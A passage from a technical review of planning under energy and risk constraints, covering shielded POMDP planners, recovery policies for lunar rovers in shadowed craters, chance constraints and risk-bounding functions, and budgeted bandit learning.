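Ajdarów and colleagues compared FiPOMDP with plain POMCP on three kinds of problem, running the tiger problems 1,000 times each and the others 100 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent never ran out of resources and the percentage in which it reached a goal before the time limit.

| Problem | Survived, shielded | Survived, unshielded | Reached goal, shielded | Reached goal, unshielded |
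|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, good hearing | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Tiger, poor hearing | 100 | 86.8 | 57.3 | 48.5 |
| Underwater, 8 by 8 | 100 | 61 | 98 | 60 |
| Underwater, 12 by 12 | 100 | 8 | 92 | 7 |
| Underwater, 16 by 16 | 100 | 4 | 87 | 3 |
| Underwater, 20 by 20 | 100 | 6 | 87 | 5 |
| Manhattan car | 100 | 99 | 50 | 56 |

In the tiger problem, the agent stands in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. It can open a door or listen first. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) adds a battery that holds 10 units. Listening uses 1 unit, and each time the agent recharges, there is a 20 percent chance that the tiger and the treasure swap places. The agent loses 10 points for every step and 5,000 for opening the tiger's door, and gains 500 for finding the treasure.

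With good hearing, the agent hears the tiger behind the correct door 85 percent of the time, so its first listen provides 0.39 bits. With poor hearing, it does so 60 percent of the time, and the first listen provides only 0.03 bits. Even ten listens, which use a whole battery, provide less than 0.3 bits in total, and recharging makes some of that information out of date. This probably explains why the agent with poor hearing so often reached the limit of 500 steps without choosing a door. The goal is to open either door, so the table doesn't show how often the agent chose correctly. With poor hearing, the average cost was 1,020 points for the shielded agent and 915 for the unshielded agent, but runs varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

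On the underwater grids, the vehicle again chooses between reliable strong moves, which use 2 units of battery here, and weak moves, which use 1 unit but may drift sideways. Its sensor reports a cell in the immediate neighbourhood of the true one. The battery holds 12 units on the smallest grid, 16 on the middle two and 20 on the largest. The time limit is 100 steps.

Without the shield, the vehicle nearly always ran out of resources on the three larger grids. Almost all unshielded failures happened this way, since on every grid only one unshielded run in 100 survived without reaching the goal. The shielded vehicles that failed were still operating at the time limit. Ajdarów and colleagues suggest that the shield also made the search more effective by removing parts of the search tree where exhaustion was inevitable.

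Computing the shield took 11 seconds for the smallest grid and 494 for the largest. With the shield computed, each decision on the largest grid took 34 seconds, compared with 29 for plain POMCP. At that speed, 100 moves take almost an hour, and the search takes most of that time.

Plain POMCP was a weak baseline. It takes no account of resource levels, so Ajdarów and colleagues treated exhaustion as a breakdown from which the agent could never reach the goal. A vehicle that ran out was therefore no worse off than one that wandered until the time limit. They planned to test an unshielded planner with a heavy penalty for running out, but report no such test. That planner would probably have survived more often, but without a guarantee, and it would have needed a well-chosen penalty, which was hard to find even for the corridor drone. The results show that the shield works as proved and that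 a planner can do well with it, but not how much of the gain a simple penalty could have achieved.

To help the search on the grids, Ajdarów and colleagues also made the simulated vehicle more likely to keep going in the same direction and tuned by hand how much the search explored. Without such help, the planner has little guidance, because the vehicle gets no signal that it is getting closer to its goal until it arrives.

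### An electric car in Manhattan

The largest test models an electric car driving in Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street. The model has 22,434 states and uses real one-way streets, charging stations and traffic data. The car always moves in the direction it chooses, but the energy it uses on each stretch of road depends on chance and on the traffic, which may be light, medium or at its peak. The car can observe its position but not the traffic level.

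This model has 56 times as many states as the largest underwater grid, yet the program computed its shield in 65 seconds. The computation was probably this fast largely because the car is uncertain only about which of three traffic conditions applies.

Here the shield raised survival from 99 to 100 percent but lowered the share of runs that reached the destination in time from 56 to 50 percent. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the car can get there quickly by a policy with a small risk of running out. Plain POMCP uses such a policy, but the shield blocks it, so the car makes slower progress.

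The explanation is plausible, but the figures are too close to establish how much the shield reduces on-time arrivals. With 100 runs each, a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance, and the difference in survival is a single run. If the figures are accurate, the shield saves one car for every six more trips that miss the time limit. That would be a poor trade-off for a delivery company, which can send a tow truck, but a good one for the operator of an underwater vehicle that nobody could recover. An exact shield can't be set to accept a small risk, because it blocks every route with any chance of exhaustion, however useful the route.

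### Larger problems and learning agents

Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation that shields require. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also combined shields with POMCP, testing four variants on problems that included a refuelling task. Plain POMCP sometimes entered unsafe states in every model, but the shielded planners never did. One method, factored shielding, replaces one large calculation with several smaller ones and can handle models with millions of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds a shield from connected parts, each of which limits how large the set of possible states can become.

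A shield can also protect an agent while it learns. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield could speed up deep reinforcement learning and improve final performance. Their agents remained safe when the researchers removed the shield after initial training, which is useful if the shield is too cautious. Without the shield, however, safety is no longer guaranteed and depends on what the agent has learned.

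### Sensors that can always be wrong

A set-based shield works best when observations rule out states. If a sensor has even a tiny chance of reporting any position from any other, no reading ever removes a state from the set. A corridor drone with such a sensor could be 99.9 percent sure it was at position 1 and still have to keep enough charge for the deepest position it might have reached.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026) reintroduce probabilities in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They assume that the designer knows how actions work but must estimate the sensor's error rates from a limited number of labelled examples. Each error rate is therefore a range, and so is the agent's belief. The shield allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability $\beta$ under every belief in the range.

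In their worked example, the agent gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The agent's updated probability for state 1 lies between 0.54 and 0.87. The shield allows an action that is safe only in state 1 when $\beta$ is 0.5 but blocks it when $\beta$ is 0.6.

This guarantee weakens with time. In the tested models, a safe action never led out of the safe region, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is $\beta^H$. With $\beta = 0.99$, that is 82 percent for 20 steps but only 37 percent for 100. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. The actual probability of staying safe may be much higher than the guaranteed one.

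Scarbro and Mangal's tests included a refuelling task on a 7 by 7 grid with fuel levels from 0 to 6. A trained agent could solve the original version almost perfectly without a shield, so they made it harder by hiding, among other things, whether any fuel was left. The resulting model had only 344 states, but a shield based on sets, like that of Carr and colleagues, was impossible to compute because too many sets could arise. Scarbro and Mangal's own guaranteed method was also impractical on this task, so they could run only a version based on sampling, which has no such guarantee. Ajdarów and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming a working fuel gauge and keeping the fuel level out of the states.

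### Disturbances without known odds

Some disturbances have no reliable probabilities, such as a person pushing a warehouse vehicle off its route. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends consumption models to such cases, although its vehicle always knows where it is. In the paper's example, a move works as intended with probability 0.8 and falls short with probability 0.2, but in either case someone may force the vehicle into a different location. The planner assumes the worst possible interference. Among policies that never use more energy than the battery holds, it looks for the one most likely to complete the task.

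The change has little effect on the thresholds against exhaustion, which are already set for the worst outcome, however unlikely it is. It matters much more for reaching the goal. If an opponent could decide the result of the gamble in the example with a capacity of 20, every attempt would fail, and the agent would shuttle between the charger and the work site forever.

Yin and colleagues also define running out of energy more narrowly than Ajdarów and colleagues do. Yin's vehicle may stop anywhere, so halting between chargers with too little energy to move does not break the rule against running out. A designer who wants the vehicle back would have to add a requirement that it return.

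### Finding out, or making the answer irrelevant

An agent does not always have to resolve uncertainty about its situation. The drone that might be at position 1 or 2 can fly home, because the same action works in both cases. Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, study agents that can create this kind of situation on purpose. They describe a rescue robot underground with 14 percent of its battery left and sensor readings that could mean either methane or smoke. It can use 6 percent to identify the gas, or the same amount to open ventilation doors that clear either one, but it cannot do both and still reach the surface.

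The required starting level is the smallest amount of fuel or charge from which some strategy can guarantee a correct recovery with a chosen confidence. When outcomes involve no noise, this level can be calculated backwards. In each situation, the agent can either use a recovery plan that works for every remaining explanation of its position, or take an action and keep enough in reserve for the outcome that needs the most fuel or charge. The required level is whichever option needs less.

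Guo and Wang tested a planner for noisy problems on simulated computer-network failures and on navigation with hidden damage. When they removed the actions that made one recovery plan work for several faults, the planner's score fell by 0.12 to 0.34. It fell just as much when they replaced those actions with others that used the same resources but left the faults needing different plans, so the benefit did not come from having more actions. An agent with little charge left may do better to use it on an action that makes an observation unnecessary than on the observation itself.

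## Limiting the probability of failure when no guarantee is possible

A return threshold or a shield can rule out exhaustion only if the designer knows the most energy each action can use, as with the corridor drone and the warehouse vehicle of Yin and colleagues. Some disturbances have no maximum. If random faults can stop a rover any number of times, and each stop drains its battery, no battery is large enough to guarantee its return. The designer can still set a chance constraint, which caps the probability of failure.

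Solar-powered rovers face this problem near the Moon's south pole, where the floors of some craters never receive sunlight. Scientists want to explore these permanently shadowed regions because probes have detected water there. A rover can't recharge in the dark, so it must get back to sunlight on stored energy. The Sun stays close to the horizon and casts long, moving shadows, so a place that is sunny now may be dark by the time a delayed rover reaches it.

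Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2023), in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions*, treat faults as a Poisson process. Faults occur at a fixed average rate per kilometre, and those on one stretch of the drive don't affect the chances on the next. With an average of $\alpha$ faults per kilometre, the probability of $n$ faults in $d$ kilometres is

$$\Pr(n) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d}(\alpha d)^n}{n!}.$$

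This is above zero for every $n$, so a constraint that must hold with certainty would keep the rover out of the shadow altogether. Carpin (2024), in *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, similarly finds that for robots whose travel times have no upper limit, no route qualifies if the permitted probability of failure is zero.

### Two kilometres from sunlight

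Suppose a rover is 2 km inside the shadow. In the main tests by Lamarre and colleagues, the rover drives at 0.1 metres per second and draws 220 watts, so the drive out takes 5.6 hours and uses 1,222 watt-hours (Wh). Faults occur once per kilometre on average. Each fault stops the rover for 5 hours while it draws 80 watts, which uses another 400 Wh. The mission fails if the charge drops below 500 Wh.

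With 2,500 Wh at the start, the rover has 778 Wh to spare, enough for one fault but not two. The average number of faults is two, so the probability of failure is $1 - e^{-2}(1+2)$, or about 59 percent. With 4,000 Wh, the rover can survive up to five faults, and the probability of failure is about 1.7 percent.

| Faults the rover can survive | Starting charge needed (Wh) | Probability of failure |
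|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,722 | 86% |
| 1 | 2,122 | 59% |
| 2 | 2,522 | 32% |
| 3 | 2,922 | 14% |
| 4 | 3,322 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 3,722 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 4,122 | 0.5% |

Even a full battery of 10,000 Wh leaves a failure probability of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. This risk is too small to justify cancelling a mission, but it violates a sure constraint.

As in the corridor, planning for the average drive leaves far too high a chance of failure. An average drive has two faults and uses 2,022 Wh, but a rover with 2,522 Wh still fails nearly one time in three. Carpin criticises planners that rely on expected travel times for this reason.

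The rover can greatly reduce its risk in little time by charging before it enters the shadow. Its panels produce about 615 watts in full sun and it uses 80 watts while waiting, so charging from 2,500 to 4,000 Wh takes about 2.8 hours.

The figures depend heavily on the fault model. If faults are twice as frequent as the designer thinks, the risk with 4,000 Wh rises from 1.7 to 21 percent. If each fault lasts 10 hours instead of 5, the risk rises to 32 percent. Lamarre and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency and duration of faults are hard to predict before a mission, and they did not test how well their method works when the estimates are wrong.

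### Finding the safest way out

In the 2 km example, only charge matters, but a real rover also has to arrive somewhere sunny at the right time. Lamarre and colleagues therefore describe the rover's state by its location, the time and its battery charge. The map consists of square cells 240 metres wide. At each step, the rover drives to one of the eight neighbouring cells or waits.

At one fault per kilometre, the rover has a 79 percent chance of crossing a cell without a fault, an 11 percent chance of having its first fault in the first half of the drive, and a 10 percent chance of having it in the second half. The model treats a first fault in the first half as a delay in the old cell, and one in the second half as a delay in the new cell.

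The rover is trying to reach a safe haven, a place where it can hibernate. A shadow may soon cover the haven for many hours, so the rover must arrive with enough charge to last through the darkness and meet a required level by a deadline. In the main tests, it had to have 1,000 Wh at the deadline, and hibernation used 40 watts. A rover that arrives 20 hours before the deadline, with no more sunlight to come, therefore needs 1,800 Wh. Lamarre and colleagues work backwards from the deadline to calculate the required charge for every place and arrival time.

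They then look for a recovery policy, which gives the best action from every state for reaching safety. If $V(x)$ is the lowest achievable probability of failure from state $x$, then

$$V(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the rover is safe,} \\ 1 & \text{if it has run out of time or charge,} \\ \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows action $a$. They solve this by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the states whose outcome is certain, like the calculation of a shield's thresholds.

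The policy can respond to each fault, unlike a fixed route. In one set of simulated drives, rovers left the same spot at the same time with the same charge but reached safety at places almost a kilometre apart, because their faults came at different points.

### How rounding hides risk

Time and charge can take any value, but a computer can store $V$ for only a limited number of states. Lamarre and colleagues used steps of one hour and 100 Wh, which gave about 2.5 million states. Most drives end between two steps, so the planner has to round, and the errors accumulate.

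One standard method rounds to the nearest stored state. Driving straight across a cell on level ground uses 147 Wh, but from any stored charge level this method rounds the drop to 100 Wh. After eight cells, the planner has subtracted 800 Wh for a drive that uses 1,173 Wh. The 373 Wh difference is almost enough to survive another fault.

Another standard method, interpolation, blends the risks of the neighbouring stored states, which can hide a sharp threshold. In the 2 km example, a rover with 2,520 Wh is 2 Wh short of surviving two faults, so its risk is 59 percent. The stored risks are 59 percent at 2,500 Wh and 32 percent at 2,600 Wh, so linear interpolation gives 54 percent.

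Rounding charge down is always cautious, because extra charge never makes the rover less safe. No such rule works for time. An hour's delay may make the rover miss the last sunlight at one place, or let it arrive at another just as the Sun reaches it. Lamarre and colleagues therefore try both the earlier and the later stored time, $\phi_L$ and $\phi_U$, and use whichever gives the higher risk:

$$\hat V(z) = \min_a \max_{\phi \in \{\phi_L,\phi_U\}} \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\phi(f(z,a)))\big].$$

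Here $z$ is a stored state and $f(z,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ before rounding. The planner picks the action with the lowest risk under the less favourable rounding, so Lamarre and colleagues call this a min-max method.

They compared the three methods on real terrain and sunlight maps of the area around Cabeus, a crater near the south pole. They chose 100 random starting states in permanent shadow, excluding those almost certain to end in success or failure. From each, they simulated a million drives with random faults and compared the share that failed with the predicted risk. They called a prediction dangerous if it was more than 0.1 percentage points too low. Both standard methods made dangerous predictions, and the min-max method made none.

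The min-max method is cautious only if the time steps are short enough to capture the peaks in risk, since it would miss a peak between two stored times. In a second experiment with 12 combinations of time and charge steps, finer steps generally brought all three methods closer to the true risk. Refining one dimension helped little when the other remained coarse.

The extra caution also accumulates. Lamarre and colleagues simulated longer drives from the place where NASA's LCROSS probe hit the Moon. They ran 100,000 trials for each of 14 combinations of rover speed and departure time. The predicted risk was always more than twice the actual risk. For the fastest rover at the earliest departure, the predicted risk was 7 percent, while the actual failure rate rounded to 0.0 percent. A mission team relying on such predictions would carry more charge than it needed or turn down drives that were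 safe enough. It could also misjudge which rover design was safer, because the error differs between designs.

These trials simulated faults with the same Poisson model that the planner used. They are good evidence that the min-max method handles rounding safely, but they can't test whether real faults follow the model.

### Visiting as many sites as the cap allows

A recovery policy brings the rover back but doesn't determine where it should go beforehand. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) presents a planner that routes the rover to as many scientific sites as possible, in a set order, while keeping the probability of mission failure below a cap.

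Planning for every possible sequence of faults would take too long. With three outcomes for each of 30 drives, there are about $2 \times 10^{14}$ sequences. The planner instead works out one route on which nothing goes wrong, and assumes that the rover will switch to the recovery policy at the first fault. The risk at step $i$ of the route is then

$$r_i = p_0\,r_{i+1} + p_1 V(x_i^{\text{fault}}) + p_2 V(x_{i+1}^{\text{fault}}),$$

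where $p_0$ is the probability of no fault, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the first fault comes in the first or second half of the drive. The recovery policy supplies both values of $V$. The planner builds the route backwards from its last site, so it already knows $r_{i+1}$ and can discard a step as soon as its risk exceeds the cap. If no route to all the sites qualifies, it drops the last site and tries again.

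After a fault, the rover looks for a new route within the cap before giving up on the remaining sites. The first calculation doesn't include the risk of this new route. Even when the rover could certainly have recovered from the fault, it may take another trip with a risk of up to 2 percent. The cap therefore limits the risk of each plan when the rover adopts it, but the risk of the whole mission could be higher.

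The first test was a mission to five sites near Cabeus, two of which were dark throughout. Faults occurred once every 5 km on average and lasted 10 hours. TEMPEST, an existing planner that ignores faults, produced a 53.4-hour route on which the risk of failure peaked at 23 percent. With risk capped at 2 percent, the new planner found a 55.9-hour route on which it peaked at 1.7 percent. The safer route was about half a kilometre longer and stayed in sunlight a little longer before entering the dark.

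Lamarre and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulated missions to compare their planner with an older method that applies dynamic programming to the whole problem, including which sites the rover has visited. Each site earned one point, and every other action incurred a tiny deduction. The new planner averaged 2.77 points and lost the rover in 1.5 percent of missions, compared with 2.79 points and 0.8 percent for the older method. The new planner's advantage was that it produced its first plan in about half an hour instead of two hours. Both averages are well below five, presumably because faults often forced the rover to skip later sites.

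In a longer simulated mission near the LCROSS impact site, the cap on the probability of failure was 5 percent. One rover and another each visited both sites and had six faults, but the first reached safety and the second could not get back. The outcome therefore depended on when and where the faults happened.

*Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026), a study of shorter movements, also found that planners work better when they account for risk from the start. Refining a path that ignored risk reduced the probability of collision by about 69 percent. Accounting for risk in the initial search produced a path with about 97 percent less risk, with similar control effort.

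Carpin caps the probability of failure without a stored recovery policy. His example is a robot that collects soil samples in a vineyard with more than 55,000 vines, too many to visit on one battery. Like POMCP, his program searches simulated futures before each move, but it also estimates the probability of exceeding the budget and removes the options that look too risky. This works with continuous budgets, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the number of simulations. If a plan's true risk is 4 percent, there is a 23 percent chance that it will fail no more than twice in 100 simulated trips and appear to meet a 2 percent cap.

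### Letting scientific value raise the cap

A fixed cap permits the same risk for an ordinary rock as for a discovery that would justify the whole mission. If the cap is low, the agent may never reach the most interesting places. If it is high, the agent may take a large risk for a slightly better sample. Ayton, Williams and Camilli (2019), in *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions*, replace the single number with a function of the expected reward:

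$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \Delta\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]\big).$$

The failure they consider is a collision with an obstacle, not running out of energy.

Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, had introduced the idea with a function that never falls as the reward rises but becomes less steep. A mission team might accept much more risk to turn a poor mission into a good one, but little more to improve an excellent one. One of their test functions was

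$$\Delta(x) = (1 - e^{-0.4x})(0.015 + 0.001x),$$

which permits no risk for a reward of zero, 0.5 percent for a reward of 1, 1.7 percent for 5 and 2.5 percent for 10.

A fixed penalty for failure can't always reproduce such a rule, just as no weighted sum of information and charge led the drone to the best plan within its budget. In an example by Ayton and Williams, the permitted risk is 0.4 percent per unit of reward. When the penalty passes 125, the agent switches from an option that is too risky to one with too little reward. It never picks the best permitted option, which lies between them.

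The rule is hard to enforce because it applies to the policy as a whole. A good find in one possible future raises the average reward, which permits more risk in another. Vulcan avoids this difficulty by checking each possible sequence of events separately. If the actions in a sequence have a combined survival probability of $S$, the program gives the sequence a risk score of $(1-S)/S$, which is 2.04 percent when $S$ is 98 percent. Dividing by $S$ compensates for sequences that end in failure, which the program scores as zero, so the average score equals the policy's probability of failure.

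The program requires each score to stay within the risk permitted for that sequence's reward. Because $\Delta$ becomes less steep as the reward rises, the average of the permitted risks can't exceed the risk permitted for the average reward, so the whole policy stays within its limit. The check also rejects some acceptable policies, which lowered the expected reward by between 0 and 3.3 percent in tests on a gambling game with two to eight moves.

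Ayton and Williams also simulated a vehicle collecting samples near two obstacles. Over nine moves there were about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ possible histories, and Vulcan found a policy in three minutes. The vehicle went through the narrow gap between the obstacles when its first samples were promising, and stayed away when they were poor.

Ayton and colleagues extended the method to underwater vehicles facing disturbances with no upper limit. MIT News' *Engineers program marine robots to take calculated risks* describes a simulated search for warm water east of Boston Harbor. At the lowest of three risk settings, the vehicle stayed in safe water and found nothing of much interest. At higher settings, it passed through a narrow chasm and reached a warm area. The team also tried the program with underwater gliders during a two-week cruise off Costa Rica, where its routes mostly matched those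 of the geologists on board. This agreement suggests the routes were sensible, but one cruise isn't enough to tell whether the program kept the probability of collision within its limit.

The same rule could apply to battery charge. Suppose the rover 2 km from sunlight may take a 2 percent risk for an ordinary site and a 6 percent risk for an exceptional one. It would need to start its drive to sunlight with 3,722 Wh after studying the ordinary site but only 3,322 Wh after the exceptional one, so it could use another 400 Wh to study the exceptional site.

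A serious drawback of this flexibility is that the reward is the agent's own estimate, so an agent that overestimates what it will find is also allowed to take more risk. Under a fixed cap, the same mistake may waste a trip but doesn't raise the permitted probability of losing the agent. In the 2022 doctoral thesis *Query-Driven Adaptive Sampling*, Ayton acknowledges that exploration is only as good as the model of the environment, and develops models that can include experts' knowledge. A designer can also make $\Delta$ level off at the largest risk that anyone would accept for any discovery.

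### How bad a failure is

A chance constraint limits how often failures happen but not how severe they are. Suppose two plans for leaving a crater sometimes take the battery below its 500 Wh floor. Plan A does so 60 percent of the time, by 50 Wh. Plan B does so 2 percent of the time, by 1,500 Wh. The average shortfall is 30 Wh for both. Plan B satisfies a 5 percent chance constraint and plan A violates it, even though plan A always leaves at least 450 Wh in the battery and plan B sometimes needs 1,000 Wh more than the battery contains.

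Conditional value at risk exposes the difference by averaging only the worst outcomes. For a loss $L$ and a chosen share $\alpha$ of outcomes, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_c \Big\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $c$ is the loss at which the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which losses in that share exceed $c$. The result for the worst 2 percent of outcomes is 50 Wh for plan A and 1,500 Wh for plan B. In the 2 km example, drives use 2,022 Wh on average, but the worst 5 percent average 3,402 Wh.

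A system can also have a good average score and still fail almost every time, as *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out. For example, if it misses its target by 1 unit in 95 percent of runs and beats it by 30 units in the rest, its average is 0.55 units above the target. The paper's remedy is a different risk measure, which lowers the score of a system whose results vary widely.

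Severity matters only when some failures are worse than others. If every failure is a total loss, counted as 1, and the probability of failure $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the conditional value at risk is $p/\alpha$, which provides no more information than $p$ itself. Lamarre and colleagues leave severity out because in their model any rover that drops below its minimum charge is lost. They concede that a real minimum might include a margin from which the rover could still recover. In *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility*, Lamarre and Kelly (2024) go further and call a simple division into safe and unsafe "overly simplified".

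Measuring the severity of failures takes more data than measuring their probability. In 10,000 simulated missions, the worst 1 percent is only 100 missions, and their average may depend on a few extreme cases, where the fault model is also least reliable.

### Who sets the cap

None of these methods determines how much risk is acceptable. Carpin lets users set the cap according to their tolerance for risk, and the scientists working with Ayton's team set the balance between risk and reward before a mission. In *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life* (2025), a paper on task planning for a mobile robot, the limit depends on the operating scenario. The paper's simulation used a 2 percent limit on the probability of falling below the minimum charge. Most tasks were well within that limit, but a few approached or exceeded it.

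Whoever sets the cap on the probability of failure must also decide what period it covers, because the risk adds up over repeated trips. Keeping the total risk below 2 percent over 20 trips into the dark would require a cap of about 0.1 percent per trip. In the 2 km example, that would raise the required starting charge from 3,722 to 4,922 Wh.

People who know a mission well may still disagree about the right limit. Lamarre and Kelly describe a dispute during the Apollo missions over rules that kept astronauts close enough to their lander to return if a vehicle broke down. Some astronauts, including Harrison Schmitt of Apollo 17, thought the rules too conservative, although their own lives were at stake. Lamarre and Kelly say that current algorithms are poor at defining and justifying a sensible attitude to risk, something human experts do well.

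A planner can at least show people the risk they are accepting. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rover, based on NASA's VIPER mission, that has 24 hours to drill at three sites and reach an exit. The planner estimates a travel time that the rover has a 90 percent chance of meeting, and uses the remaining time for detours to do extra prospecting. If the detours use all of that time, the rover has roughly a one in ten chance of finishing late.

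Scientists can ask a language-model assistant to change the plan or explain it. The assistant can run the planner repeatedly with random driving speeds, then report how often the rover succeeds and how long the slowest 10, 5 and 1 percent of trips take. In tests, only 90.9 percent of its answers were faithful to the planner's results, so a team deciding whether to risk a rover would need to check the planner's figures directly.

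## Learning when every trial uses up the budget

A lunar rover's planner can calculate the risk of a drive only because someone has given it figures for how much energy driving uses and how often faults occur. In a new place, an agent may have to learn such figures itself, and each trial uses up some of the energy supply it is learning to use.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. It doesn't know the arms' average rewards in advance. Its regret is the expected total reward from always playing the best arm, minus the expected total it earns. If one delivery route is on time 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, taking the worse route 50 times adds 10 expected late deliveries to the regret.

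A standard method, the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), gives each arm the score

$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{N}},$$

where $t$ is the round, $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. With $\alpha = 2$, at round 100 an arm tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43 and one tried five times gets 1.36. The agent plays the arm with the highest score, so it keeps returning to arms it knows little about.

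Under rules like this, regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. This growth is sublinear, meaning slower than $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The agent can tolerate early mistakes because it has many later rounds in which to use what it learned, but a budget can run out before those rounds take place.

### A budget for the whole experiment

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds resource consumption to the multi-armed bandit problem. Each trial earns a reward between 0 and 1 and uses between 0 and 1 unit of each of several resources, one of which is time. The agent knows its budgets but not each arm's average reward or consumption. The trials stop when the agent exceeds any budget.

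The benchmark for regret is the best policy available to an agent that knows all the averages, and this policy may need to mix arms. Suppose two arms each earn 1 point per trial, one using a unit from the first battery and the other a unit from the second. With 100 units in each battery, playing either arm alone earns 100 points, but alternating earns 200.

One of the paper's two algorithms, PrimalDualBwK, gives each resource a price that changes as the agent uses it:

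1. Try every arm once, and set the price of each resource to 1.
2. For each arm, calculate the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible consumption, given the results so far.
3. Play the arm with the highest ratio of plausible reward to plausible consumption at current prices.
4. Multiply the price of each resource by $(1+\epsilon)^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the arm's lowest plausible consumption of it, and return to step 2.

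For $d$ resources and a smallest budget of $B$ units, $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(d)/B}$. With time and charge as the two resources and a budget of 1,000, a trial that uses a full unit of charge raises the price of charge by 2.6 percent. As the price of a heavily used resource rises, the agent shifts towards arms that use the others.

If there are $m$ arms and the benchmark policy earns OPT, the regret is at most

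$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m\,\text{OPT}} + \text{OPT}\sqrt{m/B}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The second term is a share $\sqrt{m/B}$ of the best possible reward. For ten arms, that is about 10 percent with a budget of 1,000 units and 1 percent with 100,000. With a budget of ten units it is 100 percent, so the bound promises nothing to an agent that can afford only one expensive trial per arm.

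The budget caps total energy use but does not protect any single trial, so a drone could still run out in mid-flight. The algorithm also assumes the lowest plausible consumption, which makes untried routes look as if they need little energy. This assumption helps it find efficient routes but is unsafe for deciding whether the drone can get home. A designer can avoid the conflict by treating each round trip from the charger as one trial. The bandit algorithm then divides a season's energy among the trips, while a return filter keeps the drone from running out on each flight.

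An average limit gives even less protection because it allows bursts of heavy use. In *Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (2024), a simulated robot used 1 unit of power per step when moving empty-handed, 2 when carrying an object and none when standing still. It learned under an average power limit of 0.9 units per step. Over a million steps, it used an average of 0.886 units and earned 0.556 points per step, almost as much as the 0.558 expected from a tuned hand-written rule.

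Sometimes an agent can act freely but check only a few of the results. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) bounds the regret of an agent that acts $T$ times and can observe its target outcome at most $B$ times. Up to logarithmic factors, this limit multiplies the usual bound by $1+\sqrt{T/B}$. The factor is 2 if the agent can check every result and 11 if it can check one in a hundred.

### When running out ends the learning

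In the survival bandit, each reward, positive or negative, is added to the agent's budget. The agent starts with $B$ units, gains or loses up to 1 unit per trial, and must stop permanently if the budget reaches zero. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the examples of an investor who goes bankrupt and a medical trial that an ethics committee halts because too many patients are doing badly. A robot that gathers its own energy faces the same problem if nobody can rescue it.

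Riou and colleagues proved that no policy has sublinear regret for every set of arms. For any policy, there are arms for which another policy would earn more by an amount proportional to $T$.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 units and two arms to choose from. Each play of the good arm wins 1 unit with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, and the bad arm has these odds reversed. An agent that plays only the good arm is ruined with probability $(0.4/0.6)^{10}$, or 1.7 percent, while one that plays only the bad arm is sure to be ruined eventually. An agent that doesn't know which arm is good can drop each arm after a net loss of 5 units on it. If it plays the bad arm for long enough, it will lose 5 units there, so it is ruined only if it also loses 5 on the good arm, which happens with probability $(0.4/0.6)^5$, or 13.2 percent.

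Survivors can earn about 0.2 units per round, so the extra 11.4 percent risk lowers average earnings by about 0.023 units per round, or 23 units over 1,000 rounds and nearly 23,000 over a million. In an ordinary bandit, the agent would recover from an unlucky start and the loss per round would fade. Here, a ruined agent has no later rounds in which to recover. Betting everything on the first arm would earn more if that arm were good, but would ruin the agent if it were bad.

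Riou and colleagues call a family of policies that ration losses in this way EXPLOIT. When each trial wins 1 unit, loses 1 or changes nothing, the probability of ruin is

$$\prod_k \min\!\left(1,\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right)^{B_k}\right),$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are arm $k$'s probabilities of winning and losing, and $B_k$ is its share of the budget. No policy can improve on this for some arms without doing worse for others.

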